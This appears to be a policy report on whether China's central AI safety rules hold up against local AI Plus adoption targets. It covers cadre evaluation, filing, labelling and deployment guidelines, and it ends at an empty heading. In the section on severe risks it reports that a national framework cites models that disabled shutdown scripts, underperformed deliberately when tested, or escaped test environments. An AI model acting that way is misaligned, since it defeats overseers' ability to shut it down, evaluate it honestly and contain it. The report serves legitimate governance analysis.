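# Whether China's central AI safety requirements survive local adoption targets

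## How orders from Beijing reach a local official

China's central government wants artificial intelligence to be adopted everywhere soon, and it wants that AI to be safe. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, put both aims in one document, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document sets national targets for the spread of AI devices and agents under the initiative, usually known as AI Plus, and calls for AI development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". Other central bodies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, have added safety rules and warnings. Beijing runs few of the hospitals, schools and service counters where the AI is supposed to be used. Local officials run most of them and are graded by their superiors every year. Whether the safety requirements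 still affect what these officials do depends heavily on how Chinese government works.

China has four levels of local government below the centre: province, prefecture, county and township. Most prefectures are now cities, and the urban equivalent of a county is a district. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are cities with the rank of provinces, so their districts answer directly to a provincial-level government. Each level also has a Communist Party committee, whose secretary outranks the governor, mayor or township head. An instruction from the State Council normally passes through three other governments before it reaches a township official, and each can add to it.

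### From an opinion to a subsidy

An "opinion" is a policy instruction that creates no offences or fines. It works because the officials who receive it owe their jobs to their superiors. The State Council addressed this one to all provincial governments and ministries, and made the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, its coordinator. It told every region to "tailor implementation to local conditions" and to deliver "tangible results". This deliberately gives lower levels wide discretion over which sectors go first, who pays and, to a large extent, what counts as a result.

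Chongqing, a province-level city in the south-west, responded to the State Council's opinion in less than four months. On 13 December 2025 its government office issued *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an action plan for AI Plus. The plan opens by citing the opinion's document number and is addressed to every district and county government in the city. It also moves the national adoption target for 2027 forward to 2026.

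At the next level down, the authorities of Beijing's sub-centre (北京城市副中心), an administrative hub in the east of the capital, drafted AI subsidies, citing both the State Council's opinion and the city's own AI Plus plan for 2024–2025 as their basis. The city plan took effect before the national opinion existed, so policy does not always start at the centre. Under the draft, a company that rents computing power could reclaim up to 30% of the contract, to a limit of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) a year. A company that pays to use another company's large model could reclaim the same share, up to 300,000 yuan. A firm could also receive up to 1 million yuan if its generative AI service newly completes its filing with the CAC, a central safety procedure, and is doing well in actual use. A district can thus subsidise compliance with a safety requirement as easily as it subsidises adoption.

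Shenzhen, the southern technology hub, provides a second example of local implementation. Longgang district (深圳市龙岗区) put an office for AI and robotics in charge of its draft subsidies. Under the draft's final clause, national law and higher-level policy prevail wherever they differ from the district's rules. In neighbouring Bao'an, the district science bureau's *深圳市宝安区推动人工智能赋能产业创新发展的若干措施* (2026), in force since June 2026, names a responsible bureau beside each task, so a State Council instruction becomes an assignment for a particular office.

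Higher levels of government also press lower ones to carry out their orders. A Chongqing notice on economic growth from August 2026, reproduced by the news site Phoenix in *重庆市出台37条政策举措 进一步推动经济稳中向好* (2026), gave city departments three months, in principle, to publish detailed rules. It also required districts and counties to produce matching policies and fund them in full and on time. Only a small part of the notice concerns AI, but AI Plus passes through the same offices in the same way.

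### One office, two superiors

Orders pass from one government to the next, but they also pass from a ministry to the offices in its own field. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked for model examples of AI use in 2025, Guangdong's industry department (2025) forwarded the request, marked extremely urgent, to the industry bureau of every city in the province. Chinese officials call this line of command *tiao* (a vertical strip), and they call a local government's authority over everything on its territory *kuai* (a block).

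Most local offices answer to both a ministry's chain of command (a strip) and a local government (a block), an arrangement called dual leadership. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* gives the usual example of a city environmental protection bureau that reported to the provincial bureau and the national ministry but also worked under the mayor. *Local Governance in China* explains that the provincial bureau could instruct the city bureau but had no power over the city government.

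The local cyberspace offices that carry out the CAC's rules are in much the same position. They take professional direction from the cyberspace office one level up, while the local leadership controls their posts and budget. To stop a system that the mayor is proud of, an office has to oppose the people who will decide its staffing next year.

The alternative is vertical management, which Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, defines as a system in which lower departments report directly to upper ones instead of to local governments. Customs has long worked like this. Beijing began moving environmental monitoring and inspection to vertical management in 2016, and *Selective decentralization under the trend of centralization reforms*, a review of fifty years of environmental policy, confirms that supervision has made this shift. Kostka and Nahm (2017), in *Central–Local Relations*, see a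 broader shift under Xi Jinping, who has taken powers and discretion away from local governments in many fields. Cyberspace offices, however, remain under dual leadership, so the local superior's incentives matter a great deal.

### Who scores whom

Those incentives come largely from the evaluation of cadres, the officials of the Party and state, who number about 50 million according to *Cadre management and the Chinese Pressure System*. As a basic rule, each level appoints, scores and removes the leaders of the level directly below. A county's Party committee does this for its townships, a city's for its counties or districts, and so on up to the centre, which handles the provinces. People's Daily, in *“考得准”助推“干得实”* (2026), calls evaluation the conductor's "baton" of cadre management.

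The fullest account of how orders reach local officials is still *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (2003), by the political scientist Maria Edin. She spent seven months in 12 counties between 1996 and 1999 and interviewed some 150 officials and entrepreneurs. The counties were all in prosperous coastal provinces, so her findings may fit poorer places less well. She describes a yearly cycle in which a township's Party secretary and its government head sign performance contracts with the county, one for each field, such as industry, tax or public order. At the end of the year, the county's Party organisation department, which keeps the personnel files, calculates a total score for the township and one for each official, then ranks them against their peers.

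The rankings affected officials' pay and public reputation as well as their career prospects. In one southern Jiangsu county, officials in a middle-ranking township each received 4,600 yuan in bonuses for 1995, and the three leaders got 30% more. A Zhejiang county announced the results of the top 15% and bottom 5% at a public meeting. Few officials failed, though. Evaluators in one county rated 292 of 357 officials competent, 59 excellent and two incompetent. An official who wanted to stand out had to be near the top, and national rules capped the "excellent" grade at 15%, though some counties exceeded the cap.

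Leaders' scores are closely tied to those of their organisations. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, found that in one Hubei county in 2016, 40% of each leading official's score came directly from the result of the township, county or Party unit they ran. A mayor therefore has a personal stake in the results the city reports.

The nominal term for the head of a county or city is five years, but many move on after three or four, so an official who launches an AI system may be in another city when it goes wrong. Reshuffles cluster before the Party congress, which meets every five years. *China's New Cadre Evaluation System* (Guo, 2007) describes a massive change of personnel at all four local levels in the run-up to the congress of late 2007. The next congress is due in 2027, the same year as the first national AI Plus target date, and the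 reshuffles are already under way. Participants at a Party meeting in July 2026 complained about the "short-sighted pursuit of quick payoffs" and about new officials who disown their predecessors' commitments, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls for deepened efforts to curb pointless formalities* (2026).

### Hard, soft and veto targets

No official can give full attention to every target in the contracts, and evaluators do not weigh all targets equally. The Diplomat's *China's Secret Performance Targets* (2013) lists the order of priority as veto targets, then hard targets, then ordinary targets, which most researchers call soft.

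A hard target is numerical and affects an official's career. One Shandong township head in Edin's study had to deliver 700 million yuan of industrial output and 54 million yuan of profit in 1997. Tax revenue was a hard target in every place she visited. Growth in gross domestic product has been the most important hard target nationally, according to The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024).

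A soft target is a general duty with little consequence for failure. Climate policy was long an example. When the central leadership wrote carbon goals into cadre evaluation, the energy economist Dong Xiucheng called this a move from soft guidance to hard constraint, according to China Policy's *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*. Beijing can therefore turn a soft target into a hard one when it cares enough.

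An official who fails a veto target gets no credit for other achievements in that evaluation. Public order is the classic example. In one Zhejiang county, Edin found three events that would each cancel a township's achievements for the year: embezzlement of more than 200,000 yuan, violence that caused a death, or a demonstration of more than 50 people. Limits on births were also a veto target nationwide at the time. Counties could add their own veto targets, and one did so for cremation because graves were using up its land.

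Wang thinks this three-way scheme no longer captures evaluation under Xi. Wang's examples show how much priorities vary, with poverty relief prominent in the Hubei county and tourism in a county in Zhejiang. The categories are still useful if one checks which category a duty falls into in each place and year. Researchers developed them to describe growth, births and protests, so the category for AI adoption or AI safety can't be assumed in advance.

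### Why places compete

Ranking against peers makes neighbouring governments compete for companies. A new company brings output and tax, which both count in the scores. In the townships Edin studied, it also paid for officials' bonuses, which came from the township's own business income and not from the state budget. Districts of the same city therefore bid against each other. Longgang's draft offers up to 20 million yuan towards a company's computing costs. In March 2026 Longhua, another Shenzhen district, proposed support of up to 20 million yuan for AI agent projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

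Local officials also seek recognition from their superiors. Central ministries often try a policy in selected places first, and being named a national pilot shows superiors that a place is ahead. In September 2026 Chongqing won approval as a national pilot zone for AI applications, which the local news site Hualong celebrated as another national-level title for the city in *再添“国字号”招牌！重庆获批建设国家人工智能产业创新应用先导区* (2026). Smaller honours work in a similar way. In *关于组织开展“人工智能+”典型应用场景征集工作的通知*, Jiangsu province invited its cities to submit model uses of AI for selection, citing the State Council's opinion as the reason.

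Local governments compete on results they can count. The Bao'an district government, in *宝安区关于打造人工智能创新应用集聚区的行动方案（2025—2026年）* (2025), promised to have more than 600 AI companies and at least 50 "deep application" projects by 2026, partly to help Shenzhen live up to its national pilot titles. *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026), published by Huanqiu, lists some of the claims provinces made at their annual political meetings in January 2026, including that Beijing had the most registered large models and that Guangdong had the most specialised small AI firms, with 147. A model can be registered only by going through the CAC's filing procedure, so Beijing is competing partly on a safety step. This is unusual, because safety work can leave officials with nothing to announce, as when a security test leads an office to cancel a project.

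### What it means for a requirement to survive

Several things can happen to a central safety requirement as it passes down to local officials, and a made-up case helps distinguish them. Suppose a central rule requires public offices to test a chatbot's security before launch, and a city health bureau wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions using hospital records.

The bureau may obey, running the test, finding that a stranger can get other people's records out of the chatbot, and fixing the fault before launch. It may comply only on paper, in which case a contractor fills in the test report, nobody runs the test, and the faulty chatbot launches on schedule. It may delay, launching in March and testing in November. It may narrow the rule, testing the public chatbot but exempting the staff version, which reads the same records, on the argument that the rule covers only services to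 the public. Or it may ignore the rule.

In this report, a requirement survives only if it still changes what officials deploy, so that a system goes live with a repair, later, for fewer uses, or never. Complete paperwork alone is not enough. Delay and narrowing are matters of degree. For example, the late test protects patients who use the chatbot from November onwards, but not those who used it before. The same standard applies to binding rules and advisory warnings, since officials can act on a warning that has no legal force and neglect a binding rule.

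This standard is harder to check than a count of completed forms. If a bureau would have tested its chatbot anyway, the rule changed nothing, but from outside that bureau looks the same as one that tested because of the rule. Cases where the rule conflicts with the adoption target are more telling, because an official has to give something up to comply.

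## What Beijing asks for: adoption numbers and safety rules

In its AI Plus opinion, the State Council calls for the "adoption rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (systems that answer questions and also use software tools to carry out tasks) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035 it gives no number and describes a China that has fully entered an intelligent economy and society.

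The initiative covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Local governments have work to do in most of these fields, and in governance they also use the AI themselves. Within governance, the State Council listed city infrastructure, government services, bidding for public contracts, workplace safety inspections, disaster response and policing. It called for a "safe, steady, and orderly" approach to AI in government services. In the same paragraph, it told officials to speed up the use of AI in public bidding, where a faulty system could misdirect large sums.

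### What the 70% measures

The opinion doesn't define the adoption rate. The Chinese original uses the same term, 应用普及率, for both 2027 and 2030, although the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The original also has 等 ("and the like") after "agents", so the list of things to count is open-ended.

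Chinese planners have defined such a rate before. An annex of 5G targets, *5G 应用发展主要指标*, on the Beijing Municipal Government's site, explains each of its seven indicators. The personal adoption rate is the number of 5G mobile users divided by the national population, with a target of 40%. A separate indicator covers large industrial companies that use 5G in production, with a target of 35%. Anyone with the data can check whether the country has met these targets. The AI Plus opinion has no comparable annex explaining its indicators.

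The 70% could refer to people, devices or organisations, but official statistics mostly count people. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put generative AI users at about 250 million at the end of 2024, or one Chinese person in 5.6. CNNIC, which runs the official internet survey, also covers generative AI in its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports a newer CNNIC figure of more than 700 million users in June 2026, up 98 million in six months.

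That is about half the population. If growth continued at the same pace, the count would reach almost 1 billion by the end of 2027, or roughly 71%. If chatbot users count toward the target, China might meet it without much help from mayors, because people download chatbots on their own. But chatbot users don't necessarily use agents. According to the same survey, about 76% of internet users turn to AI mainly to ask questions. If the target means agents at work in companies and offices, China could be much further from it.

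This vagueness leaves lower governments free to choose their own measure. Suppose a county has 1,000 employees, opens accounts on an AI assistant for 800 of them, and finds that 300 use it every week. Its adoption rate is 80% if it counts accounts and 30% if it counts weekly users. Counting accounts rewards a quick launch, so a three-month delay for security testing lowers the score. Counting weekly users gives the county some reason to launch a system that works. Provinces have since set their own adoption numbers, so the choice of measure matters well below the national level.

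### Safety without a number

The phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" comes from the opinion's section on global cooperation, in a passage about the United Nations and international rules. The main safety text for domestic AI is item 14, which calls for stronger security in models, data, infrastructure and applications, and for protection against opaque models, hallucinations (false outputs that look plausible) and algorithmic bias. It also calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

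Item 14 has no figure, deadline or responsible agency. The opinion assigns a named duty to only one agency, its coordinator, the NDRC, which is not mainly a safety regulator. The State Council also wants to "optimize" the security assessment and filing of AI, which could mean tighter or easier checks. It wants better "fault tolerance" for new applications, which in Chinese policy usually means sparing people blame for honest failures. That may encourage useful experiments, but it also gives careless officials an excuse.

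The adoption rate is easy to turn into a hard target once someone defines it. The safety passage, as written, is a soft target, so a province that wants to score its cities on safety has to invent its own measure.

The State Council left the details of safety to other documents. Wang Changqing of the internet centre counted around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. The most relevant requirements here vary widely in how binding they are, and cover content, cybersecurity and personal data, reliability in public services, and severe risks such as loss of human control.

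### Content

Content control is the most developed of these areas. It is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, which the law firm White & Case describes as China's first specific regulation on such services. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out material that endangers state power or national unity and act against discrimination and false information.

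A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. A company applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the application first, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. In practice, filing works much like a licence. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first issued the technical standard for filing in 2024. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A company that builds an app on a model that has already been filed only has to register the app, which the provincial office handles alone.

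Filing also affects the adoption target directly, because smartphones are among the devices the State Council wants to spread. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services on phones had completed filing, including ones from Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung, according to the *人工智能月刊* of Merits & Tree (2026), a Beijing law firm.

The penalties in the measures themselves are a warning, public criticism, an order to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspension of the service. Fines come from other laws. For a company with millions of users, suspension is probably a greater threat than a fine.

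The measures don't apply to an organisation that uses generative AI internally without offering it to the public. This large gap covers the staff version of the hospital chatbot in the earlier example, so an official who exempts it from the measures may be reading the law correctly.

Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must add a visible label and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. The rules are binding, and a compulsory national standard sets out the format. Platforms must look for the hidden markers, and app stores must check an app's labelling before listing it, so companies do much of the checking on other companies. Huawei, for example, added a review of filing and labels to its app store.

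The newest binding rules on content and user protection are the interim measures on humanlike AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners. Five central bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the police ministry, issued the measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine or design a product to create dependence. The final text softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened child protection, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and no minor may use a virtual partner. Services must undergo a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and once they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to a University of Cologne blog.

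Ten days before the rules took effect, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, were disabling customised humanlike agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. This is a clear case of a central requirement changing what companies deploy, but it is also an easy one because no mayor had set an adoption target for virtual companions.

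### Cybersecurity and personal data

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new clause on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The clause creates no offence specific to AI. AI Safety in China described the addition as a sign of continued attention from policymakers.

The law's general duties have more practical effect. Anyone who runs a network, including one with a chatbot on it, must protect it against attacks and leaks. The amendment raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for an organisation and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual. These maximums apply to the most serious cases, such as an incident that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, allows fines of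 up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

Local police do much of the routine work. Under a national scheme for graded protection, operators sort their systems into five levels by the damage a failure could cause. They register systems at level two or above with the police, and systems at level three must pass a test every year. A bureau that operates such a system chooses and pays the licensed company that tests it.

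The large fines are meant mainly for companies. If a government office neglects its network security, the body above it orders it to fix the problem, and the officials responsible face disciplinary action. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar provision. A city health bureau's punishment may therefore depend on the same city leaders who wanted the chatbot launched. Those leaders can be severe if a leak embarrasses them, but they have little reason to look for one.

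In June 2026 the national financial regulator issued guidance on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, according to Merits & Tree. The guidance is less binding than a law, but the regulator's local branches answer to Beijing rather than to city governments.

### Reliability in public services

The document most relevant to local officials is also among the least legally binding. In October 2025 the CAC and the NDRC jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which cover government use of large models and list 13 uses, including answering questions from the public, drafting documents, assisting law enforcement and warning of disasters. Their stated purpose is to provide a "work orientation and basic reference" for departments at all levels.

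For common uses with plenty of data, such as question answering, departments should adopt only models that have completed CAC filing. Filing is a binding requirement for companies, but this document is advisory for officials. For more specialised uses, such as law enforcement, where a mistake would arguably hurt someone most, a department may train its own model on specialist data.

Before launch, a department should test the algorithms, generated content, functions and connected data, check for vulnerabilities, and fix any problems. Users should see a clear warning about the system's limits. For services to the public, the department should have a process for reviewing content, using human review, live filtering or a comparison of several models as appropriate. The model should remain an aid to staff. Officials must keep state secrets out of unclassified models and keep logs that auditors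 can check.

If every department did all this, the test in the hospital example would take place and find the exposed records. But the guidelines don't require any outside body to see the test results before launch, and they contain no penalty clause. An official who leaks personal data can still be punished under the binding laws the guidelines refer to, but one who skips the test and has no accident has only ignored advice.

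The guidelines rely more on organisation than on punishment. Provinces may run models centrally and supply them to the governments below. Prefectures must deploy within their province's requirements. Counties and townships should "in principle" use a higher level's computing power and models instead of building their own. This would leave far fewer systems to test, and the people testing them would be more likely to know how. However, "in principle" often allows exceptions, and a county leader may want an AI system branded as the county's own.

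The CAC and the NDRC warned against "digital formalism", meaning technology for show, and listed the blind pursuit of technological leadership, duplicate systems and forced use among its forms. But the same document encourages departments to explore AI agents and calls for publicity for model applications, which gives officials a reason to present something new.

Other ministries have added guidelines on integrating AI into their own fields, including education, commerce and health, according to Wang. A school or clinic may therefore get advice from both its ministry and the cyberspace office, and the same local government may be responsible for acting on both.

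### Severe risks and loss of control

China has paid more official attention to catastrophic risk from AI than its binding rules suggest. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework, TC260's main safety document, replaces versions from 2024 and 2025. It sorts risks into those inside AI systems, those that come from their use, and wider effects on society, including AI that escapes human control.

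The framework cites reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep running after being told to shut down. Other models reportedly performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 also warned about AI that improves itself faster than people can predict. Its recommendations include monitoring, emergency response and keeping AI under human control at all times. But the principles describe AI innovation as the foremost task and call for tolerance of errors in new applications.

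The framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they manage AI products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly said that the previous version had no binding force but could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. That version also included a risk-grading scheme that sector regulators were supposed to adapt to their own fields, and nobody is required to grade risks under it until they do.

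Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) argued that the CAC was using these frameworks to keep its influence while it held back on new binding rules. With the humanlike-service measures, the CAC has since returned to binding rules, at least where it sees a direct harm to users, but it has not done the same for loss of control. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss-of-control and biological risks.

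In July 2026, a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said that current frameworks don't meet the needs of safety governance. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will combine automated stress tests with human oversight. It is supposed to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard for CAC filing, which suggests that it will mostly extend existing tests. None of the six dimensions is specifically about a model escaping control.

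Outside groups do some of the missing measurement. Concordia AI, for example, independently monitors leading models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. Companies face no legal penalty if their models cross Concordia's threshold.

A national AI law could change this. The NDRC said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up the legislation, and several groups of scholars have published drafts. For now, adoption targets probably have little effect on how the most powerful models are trained, because few county governments have any say in their training. Local officials matter more when they connect a model to real systems, particularly if the model can act by itself.

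### Agents

The State Council named agents in its adoption target, but most of the safety measures written specifically for them are standards, reports and pledges. TC260's new framework has a separate appendix on managing agent risks, including excessive permissions, hijacked tools and false information planted in an agent's memory. A 90-page report from a major standards body, covered by AI Safety in China, identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. It followed a series of more improvised warnings about agents such as OpenClaw.

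In June 2026 China announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents, with a common system of digital identities. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reported that the standard was meant to cut costs and improve security so that more companies would adopt agents. In this case safety and adoption support each other, since a company has more reason to let an unfamiliar agent into its systems if it can identify the agent.

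Companies including Baidu also made a pact on personal data and agents in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes a wider convention that a research institute under MIIT launched in November with companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. One of its eight measures is to deploy agents faster in manufacturing and commerce.

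Some binding laws still apply. A company that offers a generative agent to the public must complete filing or registration, and any operator must protect its network. But the generative AI measures don't cover a county office that installs an open-source agent on its own computers for its own staff. Only general security and secrecy law and the advisory guidelines apply there. Of everything the adoption target covers, this is probably where an official has the most freedom to move quickly and faces the fewest specific safety rules.

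### Which requirements pass through local hands

Binding rules tend to be stronger than advisory ones, but a local official's influence also depends on who checks compliance. The table sorts the main requirements by who checks them.

| Requirement | Legal force | First check | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of a public AI service | Binding | Provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC, before launch | CAC and local cyberspace offices |
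| Registration of an app built on a filed model | Binding | Provincial cyberspace office, before launch | Mainly local cyberspace offices |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Binding | Providers, platforms and app stores | Cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities |
| Limits on humanlike services | Binding | The company's own assessment, at launch and at set thresholds | Central and local regulators |
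| Network and data security in a company | Binding | The company and its testers, with local police and cyberspace oversight | Regulators and police, through fines |
| Network and data security in a government office | Binding | The office and its testers, with the same oversight | Superior bodies, through discipline |
| Pre-launch tests of government models | Advisory | The department itself | No specific penalty |
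| Shared models in place of county ones | Advisory | Province or prefecture | No specific penalty |
| Framework 3.0 and agent pacts | Voluntary | The company itself | Nobody |

Few requirements bypass local government completely. The CAC makes the final decision on a large AI company's filing, and the company can't avoid that decision through good relations with a district leader. But the application starts at a provincial office, where officials may want it to succeed. Beijing's sub-centre planned to pay companies for completing the procedure, which gives the local government a reason to help them pass. That help could mean better preparation or a more generous first review. For filings, the CAC's second review limits the effect of a generous first one, but app registrations have no equivalent second review.

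Inspections after launch are also largely local. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI services with missing filings, weak content filters, poisoned data or inadequate labels, and directed local cyberspace offices to carry it out in their own areas. By July, according to Merits & Tree, they had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and with about 26,000 accounts. Beijing's office combined company self-checks, routine patrols and technical screening, while Jiangsu's opened a special channel for complaints.

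The numbers show that local offices can act against many companies when the CAC tells them to, but not how many violations the offices missed or whether the products stayed offline. The results list websites, accounts, shop items and datasets, but no government systems, perhaps because cyberspace offices depend on the local leaders who launch those systems.

Cities are also starting to write their own AI regulations. Xiamen and Hangzhou both published drafts in July 2026. Xiamen's has a chapter on safety governance, and Hangzhou's includes risk assessment and emergency response. Both are titled as regulations to promote the AI industry.

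Local governments have the most control when they deploy AI for themselves, because the same city can buy the system, test it, report it as an achievement and decide what to do if it fails. The shared provincial models in the October 2025 guidelines would separate some of these roles, because a county that uses the province's model can't skip the tests the province has already run. The county could still connect the model to a database of patient records without checking who can read them.

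## The view that local adoption pressure wins

Scholars who expect central rules to give way don't usually claim that Chinese officials defy Beijing. They claim that officials obey the order that affects their careers. When two central orders collide, as fast adoption and careful testing can, the one that superiors count tends to win. These scholars wrote about dams, taxes, births and coal mines, mostly before 2011. Applied to AI Plus, their argument has five premises:

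1. Officials who carry out a central policy have room to reshape it.
2. They use that room to please the superior directly above them.
3. That superior can count AI adoption much more easily than AI safety.
4. Adoption and safety compete for the same staff, money and time.
5. The local superiors who should catch a skipped safety step often have reasons to hide it.

If all five are true, a safety requirement gives way wherever it slows adoption, even if nobody in government ever decides to abandon it.

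### Room to reshape an order

The case for local discretion starts with fragmented authoritarianism, the theory that bargaining among ministries and localities reshapes Chinese policy even though the state is authoritarian. The China scholar Brødsgaard traces the name to a 1988 study by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, restated the theory and tested its limits. They argued that authority is disjointed below the very top of the system. A ministry and a province hold equal rank, so neither can give the other orders. Either can block a project that needs both, so they have to bargain.

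The reforms of the 1980s gave officials more freedom to act. Localities raised money outside the state budget and could spend it on their own priorities, which made them less sensitive to demands from above. National leaders also became less likely to purge or demote people for backing an idea that lost, so officials argued harder for their own projects.

Mertha (2009) argues in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* that central policy becomes "increasingly malleable" to the goals of the agencies and regions that enforce it. Beijing's AI policy leaves plenty of room for this. A city breaks no rule by counting opened accounts as adoption, and a county that builds its own model doesn't clearly break one either.

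Mertha also found that the bargaining had opened up to outsiders, which partly helps the case for safety. Journalists, campaigners and officials from marginal agencies had learned to influence policy by working within the system's divisions. An official in a seismological bureau, for example, can object to a dam on geological grounds without much fear of reprisal, because that is the bureau's job. A bureau that never objects may even look dispensable when Beijing cuts staff. In a dispute over the Yangliuhu dam project, opponents shifted their argument from economic development to the 2,000-year-old Dujiangyan irrigation works. This allowed the Cultural Relics Bureau to get involved, with the Ministry of Culture behind it.

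A city's cyberspace office could try something similar by presenting a hospital chatbot as a threat to patients' privacy. But the dam's opponents had a visible project to rally people against. Few outsiders would learn that a clinic had skipped a security test on a tool for its own staff.

### Pleasing the superior directly above

Beijing scores only provincial leaders. The provinces contain 334 prefecture-level units, 2,862 counties and 41,034 townships, according to FPRI (2024), so other local officials score almost every official who might deploy an AI system.

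O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that rural officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but neglected less measurable policies that banned excessive charges and the use of force. They attributed this to one-level-down management, performance contracts and the end of mass campaigns.

The rules that officials ignored were central policy too, so the pattern isn't simply local resistance to Beijing. Officials also took on difficult, unpopular work. They enforced birth control, probably among the most hated jobs in the countryside, because their superiors counted births.

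Many AI safety rules, like the neglected ban on excessive charges, protect people outside the government, such as a patient whose records might leak or an applicant whom a model might misjudge. These people have little say in an official's score, and the official's superior rarely sees whether the rule worked. Content rules are a partial exception, because a public chatbot that insults the national leadership would alarm the superior as well.

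Local adoption pressure could win even under a strong central government. Edin concluded that Beijing's control over local agents had increased during the reform period, and that some policies failed mainly because of the centre's own priorities and conflicting policies. On her account, Beijing could enforce AI safety if it ranked it high enough. People who expect adoption to win can accept that and add that Beijing's numerical target so far is for adoption.

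### Why counted work crowds out the rest

Economists have a general explanation for this kind of neglect. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure well. Its opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the tested material. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

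A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an official spends *t*₁ hours on adoption and *t*₂ hours on safety, and earns career credit of *w*₁ and *w*₂ for each hour. Effort has a cost *C*, which depends only on the total number of hours and rises faster as the hours get longer. The official chooses hours to maximise:

*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An extra hour takes the same effort on either duty, so the official puts every hour into the duty with the higher credit. If adoption earns three points an hour and safety earns one, the official spends all the time on adoption rather than splitting it three to one. Both duties get attention only if the credit rates *w*₁ and *w*₂ are equal.

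Raising *w*₂, the credit an official gets for safety, is the obvious remedy, but it exposes the official to more risk because the superior sees only a rough signal of how much safety work was done. A clean record may reflect careful testing or good luck. Rewarding it makes part of the official's career depend on luck, which most people dislike. In the model, the official's loss from this risk is ½*rw*₂²*σ*², where *r* measures the official's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the variance of the error in the signal. Doubling *w*₂ quadruples this loss.

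Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for other duties that compete with it. In some cases, it is best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for either duty, provided people will do some work without one. AI Plus sets a numerical target only for adoption, which is roughly the reverse of their advice, at least if local governments turn that target into career credit.

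Their other remedy is to split the work, giving the easily measured duties to one person and the rest to another. China has done this on paper by having an industry bureau promote AI and a cyberspace office check it. But under dual leadership, both offices depend on the same city leaders, who are then responsible for both duties.

The argument also assumes that safety duties compete with adoption targets. They do when a security test would delay a launch by three months, but not when a company files a public service with the CAC. The company can't legally launch without filing, and the hours spent on it also count towards adoption.

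### Inspectors who help to hide

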